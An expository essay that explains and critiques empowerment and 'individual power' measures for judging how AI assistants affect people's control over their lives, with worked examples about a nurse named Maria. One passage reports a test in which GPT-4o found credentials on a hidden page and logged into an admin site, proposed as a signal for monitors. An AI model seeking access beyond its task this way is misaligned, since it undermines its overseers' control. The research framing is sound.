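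Researchers can also deliberately leave out parts of the state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a mathematical "sensor" that selects the components an agent seeks to control. Without this selection, being able to choose the font of her letters would greatly increase Maria's empowerment, because the measure does not account for her goals.

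A less obvious choice is how much of the situation the calculation treats as known. Salge and colleagues distinguish empowerment in a particular state of the world from empowerment averaged over states that the agent cannot tell apart. The hospital software gave Maria one bit of empowerment over its decision whether or not she knew which of the eight incomplete entries mattered, because that figure is calculated for the software's actual state. Suppose instead that the calculation treats all eight entries as equally likely to be the cause, and that she has time to complete at most one. Each entry then gives her a one in eight chance of changing the decision, and her empowerment is about 0.07 bits. A true explanation raises it to one bit. An explanation that names an entry at random leaves it at 0.07 bits, though she may believe she has the full bit.

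This version is more useful for judging an assistant that explains things, but it requires a model of what Maria knows, and nobody can get that model by inspecting the software.

Most calculations of empowerment assume that people fix their whole sequence of actions in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. In closed-loop control, people can adjust their actions as they go. Suppose a hospital will ask Maria for one of two forms, with equal probability, and she gets an interview only if she sends the right one. If she has to decide before the request arrives, any form she sends works half the time, and her empowerment over getting the interview is 0.322 bits, as it was for the post. If she can read the request first, she can choose whether to get the interview, so her empowerment is one bit.

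Closed-loop calculations need a different formula, because events now affect actions as well as the other way round. The form Maria sends will match the request, yet she had no influence over the request. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990:

I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

At each step, this measure counts only how much her actions so far improve a prediction of the next state based on the earlier states. The request comes before the form, so the match between them adds nothing. Salge and colleagues expected the difference between open and closed loops to be small in most scenarios and the extra computation to be large. That may be true of mazes, but people who deal with institutions spend much of their time reacting to replies.

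Calculating a person's empowerment requires an assumption about how other agents behave. Researchers usually fix the other agents' policies and average over their actions, treating those agents as part of the environment. Suppose Maria tells her assistant to accept or decline an invitation. If it always does as she says, she has one bit of empowerment. If it disobeys one time in ten, she has 0.531 bits, and if it accepts every invitation regardless of what she says, she has none. If it always does the opposite, she has one bit, because she can get either result by asking for the other. A software update that changed the assistant's policy could therefore change her empowerment without changing her abilities.

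### Estimating empowerment in large settings

Empowerment soon becomes impractical to calculate exactly. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten. When states are continuous, as they are for a robot arm, the sums in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm become integrals, which researchers have to approximate by drawing many random samples for each action. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this sampling as too slow for a robot that has to act in real time.

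The simplest alternative is to record what people do and count what happens next. This works if they try each action many times in each state. With too few observations, random differences in outcomes look like control. If Maria tried four useless buttons once each and happened to get four different results, counting would put her empowerment at two bits.

Another approach is to train a neural network to guess which action someone took from the result that followed. If the network gives each action a probability q(a | s), then for any distribution of actions,

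I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a | s)

Researchers call the right-hand side a variational lower bound. It gets closer to the true mutual information as the guesses improve. In the two-way choice that goes wrong 10% of the time, a network that assigns 90% probability to the likelier action gives the correct value of 0.531 bits. One that assigns 70% gives only 0.363 bits, and an overconfident one that assigns 99% gives 0.323 bits.

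An estimate that is always too low might still rank situations correctly, but only if it is too low by similar amounts everywhere. Zhao and colleagues found that estimates from these methods approached the true pattern of empowerment in simple physical systems but not in more complicated ones. They also say the methods are unstable in training and need a lot of data. Their own method, which suits continuous systems such as a balancing pole, learns a simplified description of the system for which the capacity is easy to calculate.

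Contrastive learning trains a network to recognize the real future instead of guessing the action. The network receives the present situation and a set of futures, one that actually followed and others from different occasions, and learns to score the real one highest. Song and colleagues train it both with and without the action as an input. The difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action provides about the future. Each training objective is a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low.

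### The control that AI agents have

Song and colleagues built their estimator for AI agents that work in text, where counting fails because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" look like different states. Their network first converts text into numbers that are similar for similar meanings. They measure effective empowerment, averaged over the states an agent meets:

Effective empowerment = average over states s of I(action; future state | s)

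The future state is the one the agent reaches after a random number of steps, with smaller numbers more likely. Song and colleagues checked the estimates in a small grid world and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate the true values directly. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94.

When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Agents with more effective empowerment also tended to do better at the tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that the measure could be used to estimate general capability where no test exists.

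The evidence from realistic websites is more mixed. It comes from three OpenAI models, all now long out of date, tested on four kinds of site. On three of these, estimated empowerment rose with a task score that gives more credit for finishing sooner (correlations of 0.83 to 0.94), but on the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship. On a copy of Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o completed 14%, yet o3's effective empowerment was 0.39 bits and GPT-4o's was 0.71. GPT-4o needed fewer steps, and the measure seems to follow speed more closely than eventual success.

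The estimator does not use the tasks, but it learned from behaviour that Song and colleagues produced by giving the agents goals. An agent with the same abilities but a narrower set of goals would vary its actions less and score lower. The scores are therefore comparable only between agents that worked on similar tasks.

In another test, they removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and put the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.365 bits on average, compared with −0.127 for invalid ones. The true value cannot be negative, so the second figure is off by at least 0.127 bits, which is a large error relative to these scores. Still, the difference suggests that a monitor could detect when an agent is gaining access to something important without needing a list of forbidden actions.

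All of these figures describe the AI's control over its environment, not the user's control. If Maria's assistant obtained the password to her bank account, its empowerment would rise, while hers might stay the same or fall. To measure hers, researchers would have to vary her actions and see what changes. Song and colleagues also point out that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones, and that their measure leaves out influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. Leaving out that influence is a serious limitation when measuring an assistant, since much of its influence comes from what it tells people.

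### Do people seek empowerment?

If people care about having control for its own sake, there is a stronger case that empowerment measures something that matters to them. The largest study, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29,493 people playing Little Alchemy 2, who made about 4.7 million attempts to combine elements into new ones. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and can discover up to 720 elements. The game offers no reward beyond the discoveries.

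Brändle and colleagues treat an element as more empowering when it can lead to more new elements. "Human", which players make from clay and life, leads to 83 others, while "alien" leads only to "UFO". This measure is related to channel capacity, which in a predictable world is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, but the two are not the same. Players do not know in advance what each element leads to, so the researchers estimated players' expectations with neural networks trained on word meanings and parts of the game.

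They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Expected empowerment predicted players' choices better (coefficient 0.38) than a preference for elements the player had rarely used (0.22). Players were also more likely to keep going after making an empowering element.

Part of this may reflect a simpler wish for combinations to work at all, because a failed combination provides no empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the coefficient was 0.08, still clearly above zero. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because this analysis used the game's real structure instead of players' estimated expectations. The researchers acknowledge that players may have followed other strategies, such as trying to make a solar cell.

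The researchers paid 97 people to play a smaller version of the game and 98 to play the same version with scrambled pictures and made-up names. Empowerment predicted choices in the meaningful version (0.30) but not in the scrambled one (−0.05). This fits the idea that people use what they know about the world to guess which items will lead to others. Someone facing a system she cannot interpret may want more control but not know how to get it.

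Other studies offer similar but inconclusive evidence. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) mentions experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was higher. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (2026), Lidayan, Du and colleagues let adults and children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a game of gathering materials and building tools, for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective. The researchers estimated each player's empowerment by applying the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to the recorded results of the player's actions. Adults and children with higher empowerment reached more of the game's milestones.

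That correlation doesn't show that a desire for empowerment drove the players. Lidayan and colleagues added up empowerment over all the states in a player's record, so players who got further for any reason had more states to count. The variety of states players visited also correlated with progress in both age groups.

In Little Alchemy 2, players keep every element they make, so they never have to give up one option to gain another, whereas Maria does when she takes a job or signs a mortgage. The games are good evidence that many people like to open up possibilities when they have to give up little to do so, but much weaker evidence of how far people would go to keep their options open when they have something particular to lose.

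## Empowerment in control theory

Most of the calculations so far counted separate outcomes, such as the cells of a maze. But the angle of a pendulum or the balance of a bank account can take infinitely many values, and Salge and colleagues point out that the channel capacity could then be infinite if there is no noise. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines, has ways of describing influence over such quantities. They make empowerment much quicker to calculate and show in which kinds of situation it is high.

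### What inputs can reach and measurements can show

A system is *controllable* if its inputs can bring it to any state. Suppose one valve heats two identical rooms equally. Turning it can warm both rooms but cannot change the difference between their temperatures, so most combinations of temperatures are out of reach. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese give an example with this structure in *Reachability of DT LTI Systems*. They call the property reachability and use "controllability" for the ability to bring any state to zero, but the two properties differ only in systems that erase part of their own state at each step.

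A system is *observable* if measurements over time can distinguish any two starting states. *Observability*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, describes an oscillating particle whose position is recorded at regular intervals. If the interval is half the particle's cycle and the first record shows the particle at its midpoint, every later record will too, and the records will be the same as those of a particle at rest there.

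*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes empowerment as a generalisation of controllability and observability. An action adds to empowerment only if it changes something and the agent can sense the change. Engineers usually express controllability and observability as numbers of dimensions, while empowerment also accounts for noise and the strength of the influence. But a single number of bits does not show which directions a person controls. For example, a valve that heats two rooms equally could give someone several bits of empowerment over the rooms' average temperature and none over the difference between them.

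The *controllability Gramian* keeps the directions separate and grades them. Take a system that follows x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k), where x is the state, u is the input, and A and B are fixed matrices. After n steps from zero, the state is a matrix R times the list of inputs, with

R = [Aⁿ⁻¹B, …, AB, B]  and  Gramian W = R·Rᵀ

Each eigenvector of W is a direction in which the state can move, and its eigenvalue λ measures how easily. According to *Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* (2018), the least energy that moves the state one unit in that direction is 1/λ, where energy means the sum of the squared inputs. The move takes a quarter of a unit of energy if λ is 4, and 100 units if λ is 0.01. A direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 still counts as controllable, though using it would rarely be practical.

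### From small pushes to bits

A pendulum is not linear, because the effect of a push depends on where the pendulum is. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, deal with this by assuming that the agent's actions are small. Their calculation has five steps:

1. Work out the path the system would follow from its present state with no actions and no noise.
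2. For each moment on the path, work out how much a tiny action there would change each later state. This is the action's immediate effect, multiplied by the factor (a matrix, if the state has several parts) by which each following step enlarges or shrinks a small deviation.
3. Put these numbers in a sensitivity matrix F, with a row for each later state and a column for each action. For small actions, the change in the states is F times the actions, plus noise. Ordinary empowerment uses only the rows for the final state.
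4. Treat this as a communication channel with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, and split it into independent directions. Each direction multiplies its input by a number sᵢ, called a singular value of F.
5. Divide a limited action budget P among the directions so that the capacity is as large as possible.

If the noise in every direction has a variance of one, the result is

Capacity = max over p₁ + p₂ + … = P of ½ Σ log₂(1 + sᵢ²pᵢ)

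Engineers call the last step *water-filling*, because the solution resembles pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor. The floor under each direction has height 1/sᵢ², and the direction's share of the budget is the depth of water above it. Suppose two directions have s² = 4 and s² = 1, so their floors are at 0.25 and 1. The first 0.75 units of budget all go to the more responsive direction, and the two directions share the rest equally. A budget of 1 therefore splits into 0.875 and 0.125, which gives 1.17 bits.

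The formula should use the squares of the singular values of F. Power is the average of a squared signal, so a direction that makes a signal three times larger makes its power nine times larger. Tiomkin and colleagues, Salge and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all print the formula with unsquared singular values, which is correct only if they are the singular values of F·Fᵀ, since those are the squares of the singular values of F. In a linear system, F·Fᵀ for the final state is the Gramian, so the formula should use the Gramian's eigenvalues. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) writes the capacity in terms of the spread of final states, which produces the squares automatically.

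The simplest example has one state and one input:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k)

Here a is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next step. After three steps,

x(3) = a³x(0) + a²u(0) + a·u(1) + u(2)

The sensitivities to the three inputs are a², a and 1, so there is only one direction, and its s² is 1 + a² + a⁴. Let the total input power and the measurement noise variance both be one.

| | a = 1.2 | a = 0.5 |
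|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the first, second and third inputs | 1.44, 1.2, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| s², which is also the Gramian | 4.51 | 1.31 |
| Least energy to move the final state by one unit | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Share of the budget spent on the first input | 46% | 5% |
| Capacity, ½ log₂(1 + s²) | 1.23 bits | 0.60 bits |

Without the squares, the capacities would be 0.82 and 0.55 bits. Both versions rank the two systems in the same order, as they always do when there is only one direction. With several directions, they divide the budget differently, so their rankings can differ.

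The two systems differ more over longer horizons. When a is 1.2, the effects of early actions keep growing, and the capacity over ten steps is 3.21 bits. When a is 0.5, those effects fade, and the capacity never exceeds 0.61 bits however long the horizon. A *Lyapunov exponent* is the long-run rate, on a logarithmic scale, at which a small disturbance grows or shrinks. Here it is log₂ a, or 0.26 per step for the first system and −1 for the second. Over a long horizon, each extra step adds about 0.26 bits to the first system's capacity, the same as its exponent. Tiomkin and colleagues show that one block of the sensitivity matrix, the effect of a single action on the very distant future, gives what they call control Lyapunov exponents, which count only the disturbances that the agent's own actions can produce.

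### Pendulums that stand up

Tiomkin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum, a one-kilogram weight on a one-metre rod. The motor could exert at most 1 newton metre of torque, about a tenth of what is needed to hold the rod horizontal. The controller had the equations of motion but no instruction to lift the pendulum. It always chose the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment, calculated half a second ahead. It rocked the pendulum back and forth until the pendulum had enough energy to reach the top, which took about 13 seconds, and then kept it there with very small torques. Two related versions, one of which maximised the control Lyapunov exponent, took about 10 seconds. The method also balanced a pole on a moving cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint.

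Empowerment is highest in the upright position because small deviations grow there. In half a second, a slight push at the top moves this pendulum's weight about 2.3 times as far as the same push at the bottom, where gravity pulls the weight back.

Jung and colleagues had earlier got similar results by sampling instead of linearising. Their pendulum moved almost as if it were being controlled to stand up as fast as possible. Their simulated bicycle stayed up from a wide range of starting angles, as expected, since a fallen bicycle has zero empowerment. A two-part gymnast swung up into a handstand and held it, though one of its three available actions was a ready-made balancing routine. When the controller had to learn the pendulum's physics while controlling it, it needed 3 attempts. A standard learning algorithm with an explicit reward needed between 23 and 165, but eventually scored better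 on that reward, about 78 compared with 56 for the empowerment controller. The difference in speed is hard to interpret because the standard algorithm divided the possible states into a grid, while the empowerment controller used a smooth model that generalises from fewer examples.

Chung and colleagues measured how much of the time a pendulum stayed within about six degrees of upright after the initial swing. They tested four planning methods, each with empowerment alone and with empowerment plus a small reward for being upright.

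| | Empowerment alone | Empowerment and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 23–59% | 78–100% |
| Pole on a cart | 22–81% | 60–100% |
| Double pendulum | 0–3% | 0–86% |

The reward alone failed on all three because the planners almost never reached the top by chance and so had nothing to learn from. Empowerment brought the pendulum to places where the reward could be useful, but it was a poor substitute for a goal. Chung and colleagues also found that their method was very sensitive to the horizon and that a longer horizon was not always better.

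All of these tasks suit empowerment because the designers' goal was the position where small actions have the most effect. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment would fail if the goal were to hold the pendulum at a slant. They consider that goal unnatural unless someone specifies it. That may be true of pendulums, but people often have goals that can't be identified from their circumstances alone.

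### When a person prefers stability

Suppose Maria can stay in her permanent hospital post or start a nursing agency. On the ward, half of any deviation from her planned income carries over to the next month. At the agency, losing one client tends to lead to losing others, and a deviation grows by a fifth each month. These are the two systems in the worked example, so the agency gives her about twice as much empowerment over three months. But if she starts $100 short and does nothing about it, after three months she will be $173 short at the agency and only $12.50 short on the ward. She could reasonably prefer the ward, especially if she is often ill or has small children and can't always correct a shortfall in time.

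The effects of bad luck grow in the same way as those of her own efforts. If each month also brings a random shock with a variance of one, the capacities fall to 0.43 bits for the agency and 0.32 for the ward. The agency still scores higher, even though the shocks cause more than three times as much variance in her income there as on the ward. Empowerment depends on how clearly her actions show up in the result, with no penalty for a wide range of results. Tiomkin and colleagues ask whether maximising empowerment could make a system unstable. They expect limited power to prevent runaway behaviour but leave the formal analysis for later.

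An AI assistant could make the agency look safer than it is. If the assistant corrected every small problem as it arose, Maria might have a steady income and little work to do. When the assistant failed, she would have to take over a business in which mistakes grow quickly, possibly without any practice.

The size of the budget can also change which option scores higher. Suppose one job gives Maria strong control over her income but none over her hours (s² of 9 and 0), and another gives her moderate control over both (4 and 4). With a budget of 1, the first job scores 1.66 bits and the second 1.58. With a budget of 4, the order reverses, to 2.60 and 3.17 bits. So if she has little time or money to spare, the job that gives her no control over her hours scores higher. *Heterogeneity of Central Nodes Explains the Benefits of Time-Varying Control* (2016) similarly criticizes engineers for adding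 up the Gramian's eigenvalues, since the total can rise while the directions that are hardest to control are neglected.

### What small signals leave out

Many of the actions that matter most in a person's life are large, and the small-signal calculation can misjudge how much control they give. Suppose Maria needs 60 points on a licensing exam and would get 40 without studying. Three months of study would get her through, but the calculation gives her almost no control over whether she gets the licence, because a few more minutes of study would not change the result. If she were right at the pass mark, a few minutes could decide the result, and the same calculation would make her control look very large. Salge and colleagues note that the linear approximation blurs the sudden appearance of new options, which exact empowerment detects well.

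The calculation also measures everything relative to a path on which the agent does nothing. A motor can be switched off, but it is unclear what doing nothing would mean for Maria. It could mean carrying on as usual, which still involves getting up at five and working a shift, or staying in bed, which would soon lose her the job. Chung and colleagues allow the starting path to contain actions. This suits people better because researchers could then measure small changes to the plan a person is already following, though they would still have to know that plan.

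The budget and the noise require similar choices. Limiting the average squared action is mathematically convenient, but Salge and colleagues accept that other limits would often be more realistic. Maria, for instance, can't save up unused hours of sleep and use them all in March. The noise determines how much two outcomes must differ to count as distinct. Jung and colleagues chose both the noise and the horizon by trial and error for each machine. For Maria, someone would have to decide whether $50 a month is as noticeable as an hour with her children, and that decision could determine which job scores higher.

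Finally, the pendulum controller either had the equations of motion or could learn them from repeated, harmless attempts. Maria has no equations for her career and will probably start an agency only once. The calculation is also open-loop, like most empowerment calculations. This is most misleading in unstable situations, where she stays out of trouble by noticing a problem early and changing course.

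## Measuring power by the goals a person can reach

Empowerment counts every difference a person can make to what happens, including differences she doesn't care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid as an example of a morally neutral ability. A shop with twenty such brands would give a person log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits of empowerment, more than the 4 bits she would get from a free choice among sixteen careers.

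Counting options does match how people judge freedom. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira et al. asked people in several countries to rank sets of options. A large majority ranked the sets by size when judging how much freedom they offered, but people used much more varied rules when judging which set would make someone better off. The shopper may therefore be freer in the everyday sense without being better able to live as she wants.

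The economist Amartya Sen argued that any account of freedom of choice must answer the question "Choice of what?" Economists usually answer with the goods a person can afford. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, objected that two people with identical bicycles differ greatly in how freely they can move about if one of them is disabled. Measuring their satisfaction doesn't help, because the disabled person may have come to terms with her situation and take pleasure in small things. Sen looked instead at what people can do and be, such as moving about freely, being well nourished or avoiding an early death. He called these achievements functionings, and a person's capability is the range of functionings open to her. A person can have a legal right to do something without having the capability to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who is allowed to vote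 but cannot get to a polling station 200 kilometres away.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) turned this idea into a formula that an AI system could calculate. The system takes a long list of goals Maria might have and calculates how likely she would be to reach each one if she tried. It does not try to find out what she wants, since people's goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

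### One goal at a time

A goal in this calculation is a set of states in which something the person might want is true. Her *goal-attainment capability* for goal g in state s, written C(s, g), follows three rules:

- C(s, g) = 1 if g is already true in s
- C(s, g) = 0 if events end in s without g
- C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, in all other cases

The average assumes that the person pursues g and that everyone else, including the assistant, behaves as predicted. The discount factor γ is slightly below one, so a goal she reaches later counts for less.

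Suppose Maria wants a job on the children's ward. She can apply this month and again next month, with a 50% chance each time, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With one attempt left, her capability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With two attempts left, it is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 0.65. Without discounting, her chance of getting the job would be 75%.

Heitzig and Potham derive part of this formula from axioms. For example, capability must be zero only if the person cannot reach the goal, and it must rise when her prospects in the next state improve. These axioms allow many other formulas, and they say they chose the discounted average because it was the simplest.

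Capability depends on what a person would actually do. Unlike the usual form of empowerment, it therefore rises when Maria learns which entry in her application caused the rejection, and falls to zero if she has time for only one attempt and uses it on the wrong entry.

### Combining the goals

*Individual power* combines these capabilities into a score in bits:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than one. Heitzig and Potham reach this form through a series of requirements:

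1. All goals count alike, and being more able to reach any of them increases power. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which of them ranks higher. The score must then come from transforming each capability in the same way and adding up the results.
2. Adding an impossible goal to the list changes nothing, so a capability of zero must contribute zero.
3. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. A high capability must therefore count for more than its proportional share.
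4. Discounting all capabilities by the same factor never changes which of two situations ranks higher. Only a power, C^ζ, satisfies this along with the earlier requirements, and the third requirement makes ζ greater than one.
5. If two parts of a person's life do not affect each other, her power over both together is the sum of her power over each. This requires the logarithm.

The third requirement is included because people should count as having more power when they can rely on the results of their choices. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes contributes 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, has a 50% chance of reaching whichever one she aims for. With ζ = 1, she would also contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham consider the natural choice, she contributes only 4 × 0.25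 = 1.

| What Maria can do | Individual power (ζ = 2) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Reach any of four outcomes for certain | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Choose between two coin tosses with different outcomes | 0 | 1 bit |
| Choose between two outcomes, with a 10% chance of getting the other one | 0.70 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Nothing: the outcome is always the same | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing: one of four outcomes happens at random | −2 bits | 0 |

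In these cases, only the final outcomes count as goals. In Heitzig and Potham's full version, a person's present situation also satisfies at least one goal on the list, so her score cannot fall below zero.

The preference for reliability is open to dispute. Suppose Maria has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals she pursues, and an assistant makes two of them certain and the other two impossible. Her score rises from 0 to 1 bit, but if she is equally likely to want any of the four, her chance of getting the one she wants is still 50%. The change helps her if she can adapt her plans to the goals that are now certain, but harms her if she strongly wants one of the others. A system that maximised the score would also have an incentive to abandon the hardest goals.

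Because the calculation includes the assistant's behaviour, researchers can find a person's unaided power by repeating it with the assistant absent or failed. Suppose Maria could once reach each of four goals with 60% probability, which gave her 0.53 bits of power. With an assistant, she reaches each with 90% probability and has 1.70 bits. If her own skills have faded so much that she would now succeed only half the time without it, her unaided power is 0. Researchers need both current figures to see that her power has more than tripled and that she has become dependent on the assistant.

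### People who choose imperfectly

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) allows for people who are not fully rational, meaning that they don't always take the action most likely to bring about their goal. It describes a person who acts partly from habit and otherwise usually chooses what suits her goal, but sometimes makes a mistake. A number β (beta) sets the precision of these choices. At β = 0 they are random, and the higher β is, the fewer mistakes she makes.

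Suppose an assistant can show Maria any number of vacancies, k, and each would satisfy a different goal. The vacancy she wants gets a weight of e^β and each of the others a weight of 1, so she picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). Her individual power is log₂ k plus ζ times the logarithm of that probability. Each extra vacancy adds a goal she could reach but makes her slightly less likely to reach any particular one. The two effects balance at

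k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number is about 6.

| Vacancies shown | Chance of picking the one she wants | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising because it measures only what Maria's actions could bring about, not whether she would manage to choose the right one, so an assistant that maximised it would show her every vacancy in the country.

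The formula should not decide how many vacancies a real assistant shows. With six vacancies, the number the formula rates best, Maria picks a job she does not want four times in ten, an error rate few people would accept when choosing a career. Raising ζ to 3 cuts the best number to about three, and she then picks correctly 79% of the time. Changing β has an even larger effect, since raising it from 2 to 4 increases the best number from 6 to 54. The model also treats every unwanted vacancy as equally tempting, but a real list of a hundred jobs is much easier to handle if Maria can sort it by distance and pay. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, so an assistant could raise her score by helping her choose better or by shortening the list.

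### How the measures are related

Individual power, unlike empowerment, depends on a list of goals, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that the two are connected through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events that follows. It measures how much an observer who did not know Maria's goal could learn about it by watching what happened. With four equally likely goals, it is at most 2 bits.

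They showed that, in every situation,

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by her actual actions ≤ empowerment

The floor comes from an observer who assumes that people get what they want. If Maria ends up on the children's ward, the observer guesses that this was her goal, and the guess is right at least as often as she succeeds. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, converts that success rate into a minimum number of bits. For N possible goals,

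floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I / N

Here I is her individual power, e is the highest possible rate of wrong guesses, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The floor is zero if e equals the error rate of random guessing. If she reaches each of two goals 90% of the time and ζ = 1, then 2^I is 1.8 and e is 0.1, so the floor is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The argument applies only to goals that cannot both come true and are equally likely in advance.

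The other two steps are simpler. Maria's goal can affect the world only through her actions, so events cannot reveal more about her goal than her actions convey. The amount her actions convey is her effective empowerment, which cannot exceed her empowerment.

High individual power therefore guarantees some goal revelation and some empowerment. Two examples from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the reverse does not hold.

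### Useless switches and crossed wires

In the first example, a person stands in a hall with four rooms and a panel of seven switches. She wants to be in one of the rooms and has three moves. An assistant can either lock the doors and turn on the panel, or open the doors and turn off the panel.

With the panel on, she can flip one of the seven switches or wait at each of the three moves, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors open, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three moves and then stays there, or she can never enter one, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore lock the doors, even though she can reach all of her goals with the doors open and none with them locked.

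| | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching her goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors locked | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Doors open, switches dead | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

Counting histories makes the gap larger, but the panel also scores higher than the rooms under the older definition, which counts only final states. The panel scores 6 bits for 64 possible settings, and the rooms score 2.32 bits for five possible positions. Adding switches would widen the gap without limit. Researchers could avoid this by leaving the switches out of the calculation, as some do when they select which parts of a state an agent should control. But deciding that the switches don't matter to her is a judgement about her goals.

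The other example shows that goal revelation can be high even if a person never gets what she wants. Suppose Maria asks for either a day shift or a night shift by pressing one of two buttons. The system gives her the shift she asked for 90% of the time and otherwise gives her none. An observer learns her goal whenever she gets a shift and learns nothing when she doesn't, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Then someone swaps the wires, but Maria keeps pressing the same buttons. Every day shift now shows that she wanted nights, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. Her capability for both goals falls from 0.9 to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

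Maria would probably notice the swap after a few wrong shifts and start pressing the other button. A swap like this is more worrying when people make a decision only once, or when its results take years to appear. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that other researchers had found a similar problem with assistive devices, where shuffling the keys left the information between commands and results unchanged. Those researchers assumed that users would give less consistent commands through a confusing device. Measuring capability doesn't require that assumption because it compares the result with what the person was trying to do.

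### How often the measures agree

Both examples are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures on their 50,000 random simulated states, in 1,000 groups of 50. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8% of the groups, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. In these simulations, ranking states by the floor is the same as ranking them by individual power.

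Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate this agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. The measures also came close when they disagreed. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96% of the states in its group. But the agreement was weaker in settings with more actions and outcomes.

The simulations were also unusually favourable to agreement between the measures. Every outcome was a goal, so no switches were useless, and no one had swapped the wires. The simulated people always chose the best action. The calculation used ζ = 1, although the axioms require a higher value, so it left out the extra credit for reliability. In a product with hundreds of settings and users who misunderstand some of them, the measures would probably agree less often.

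The simulations also show why events reveal so little about people's goals. The initial uncertainty about the goal was 2.32 bits. On average, 1.69 of those bits remained because the outcomes of actions were random, and only 0.14 remained because different goals led to the same action.

### What a company could measure from its logs

Individual power depends on what people would do if they had goals they may not have, and nobody can observe that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derived another lower bound on goal revelation, which a company could estimate from records of real interactions. It uses two figures. P is the share of interactions in which the user reached the goal she was pursuing. K is the average number of goals on the list that an interaction satisfied, whether or not she wanted them. With N goals on the list, K/N is the rate at which a randomly chosen goal would come true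 by chance. Then

goal revelation ≥ P log₂[P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

Unlike the lower bound from individual power, this one allows goals to overlap. Suppose a list has ten goals, users reach their goal 80% of the time, and each interaction satisfies an average of K = 1.5 goals. The bound is then 1.51 bits. If an update cuts the success rate to 50% and K stays the same, the bound falls to 0.49 bits.

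To calculate it, the company needs a list of goals, a rule for where one interaction ends and the next begins, and a record of which goals each interaction satisfied. It also needs to know which goal each user was pursuing, which is the hardest part because a request may not reveal the user's goal. Someone who asks for a resignation letter may want to quit or to see how quitting would feel. Asking users would help, but only some would answer.

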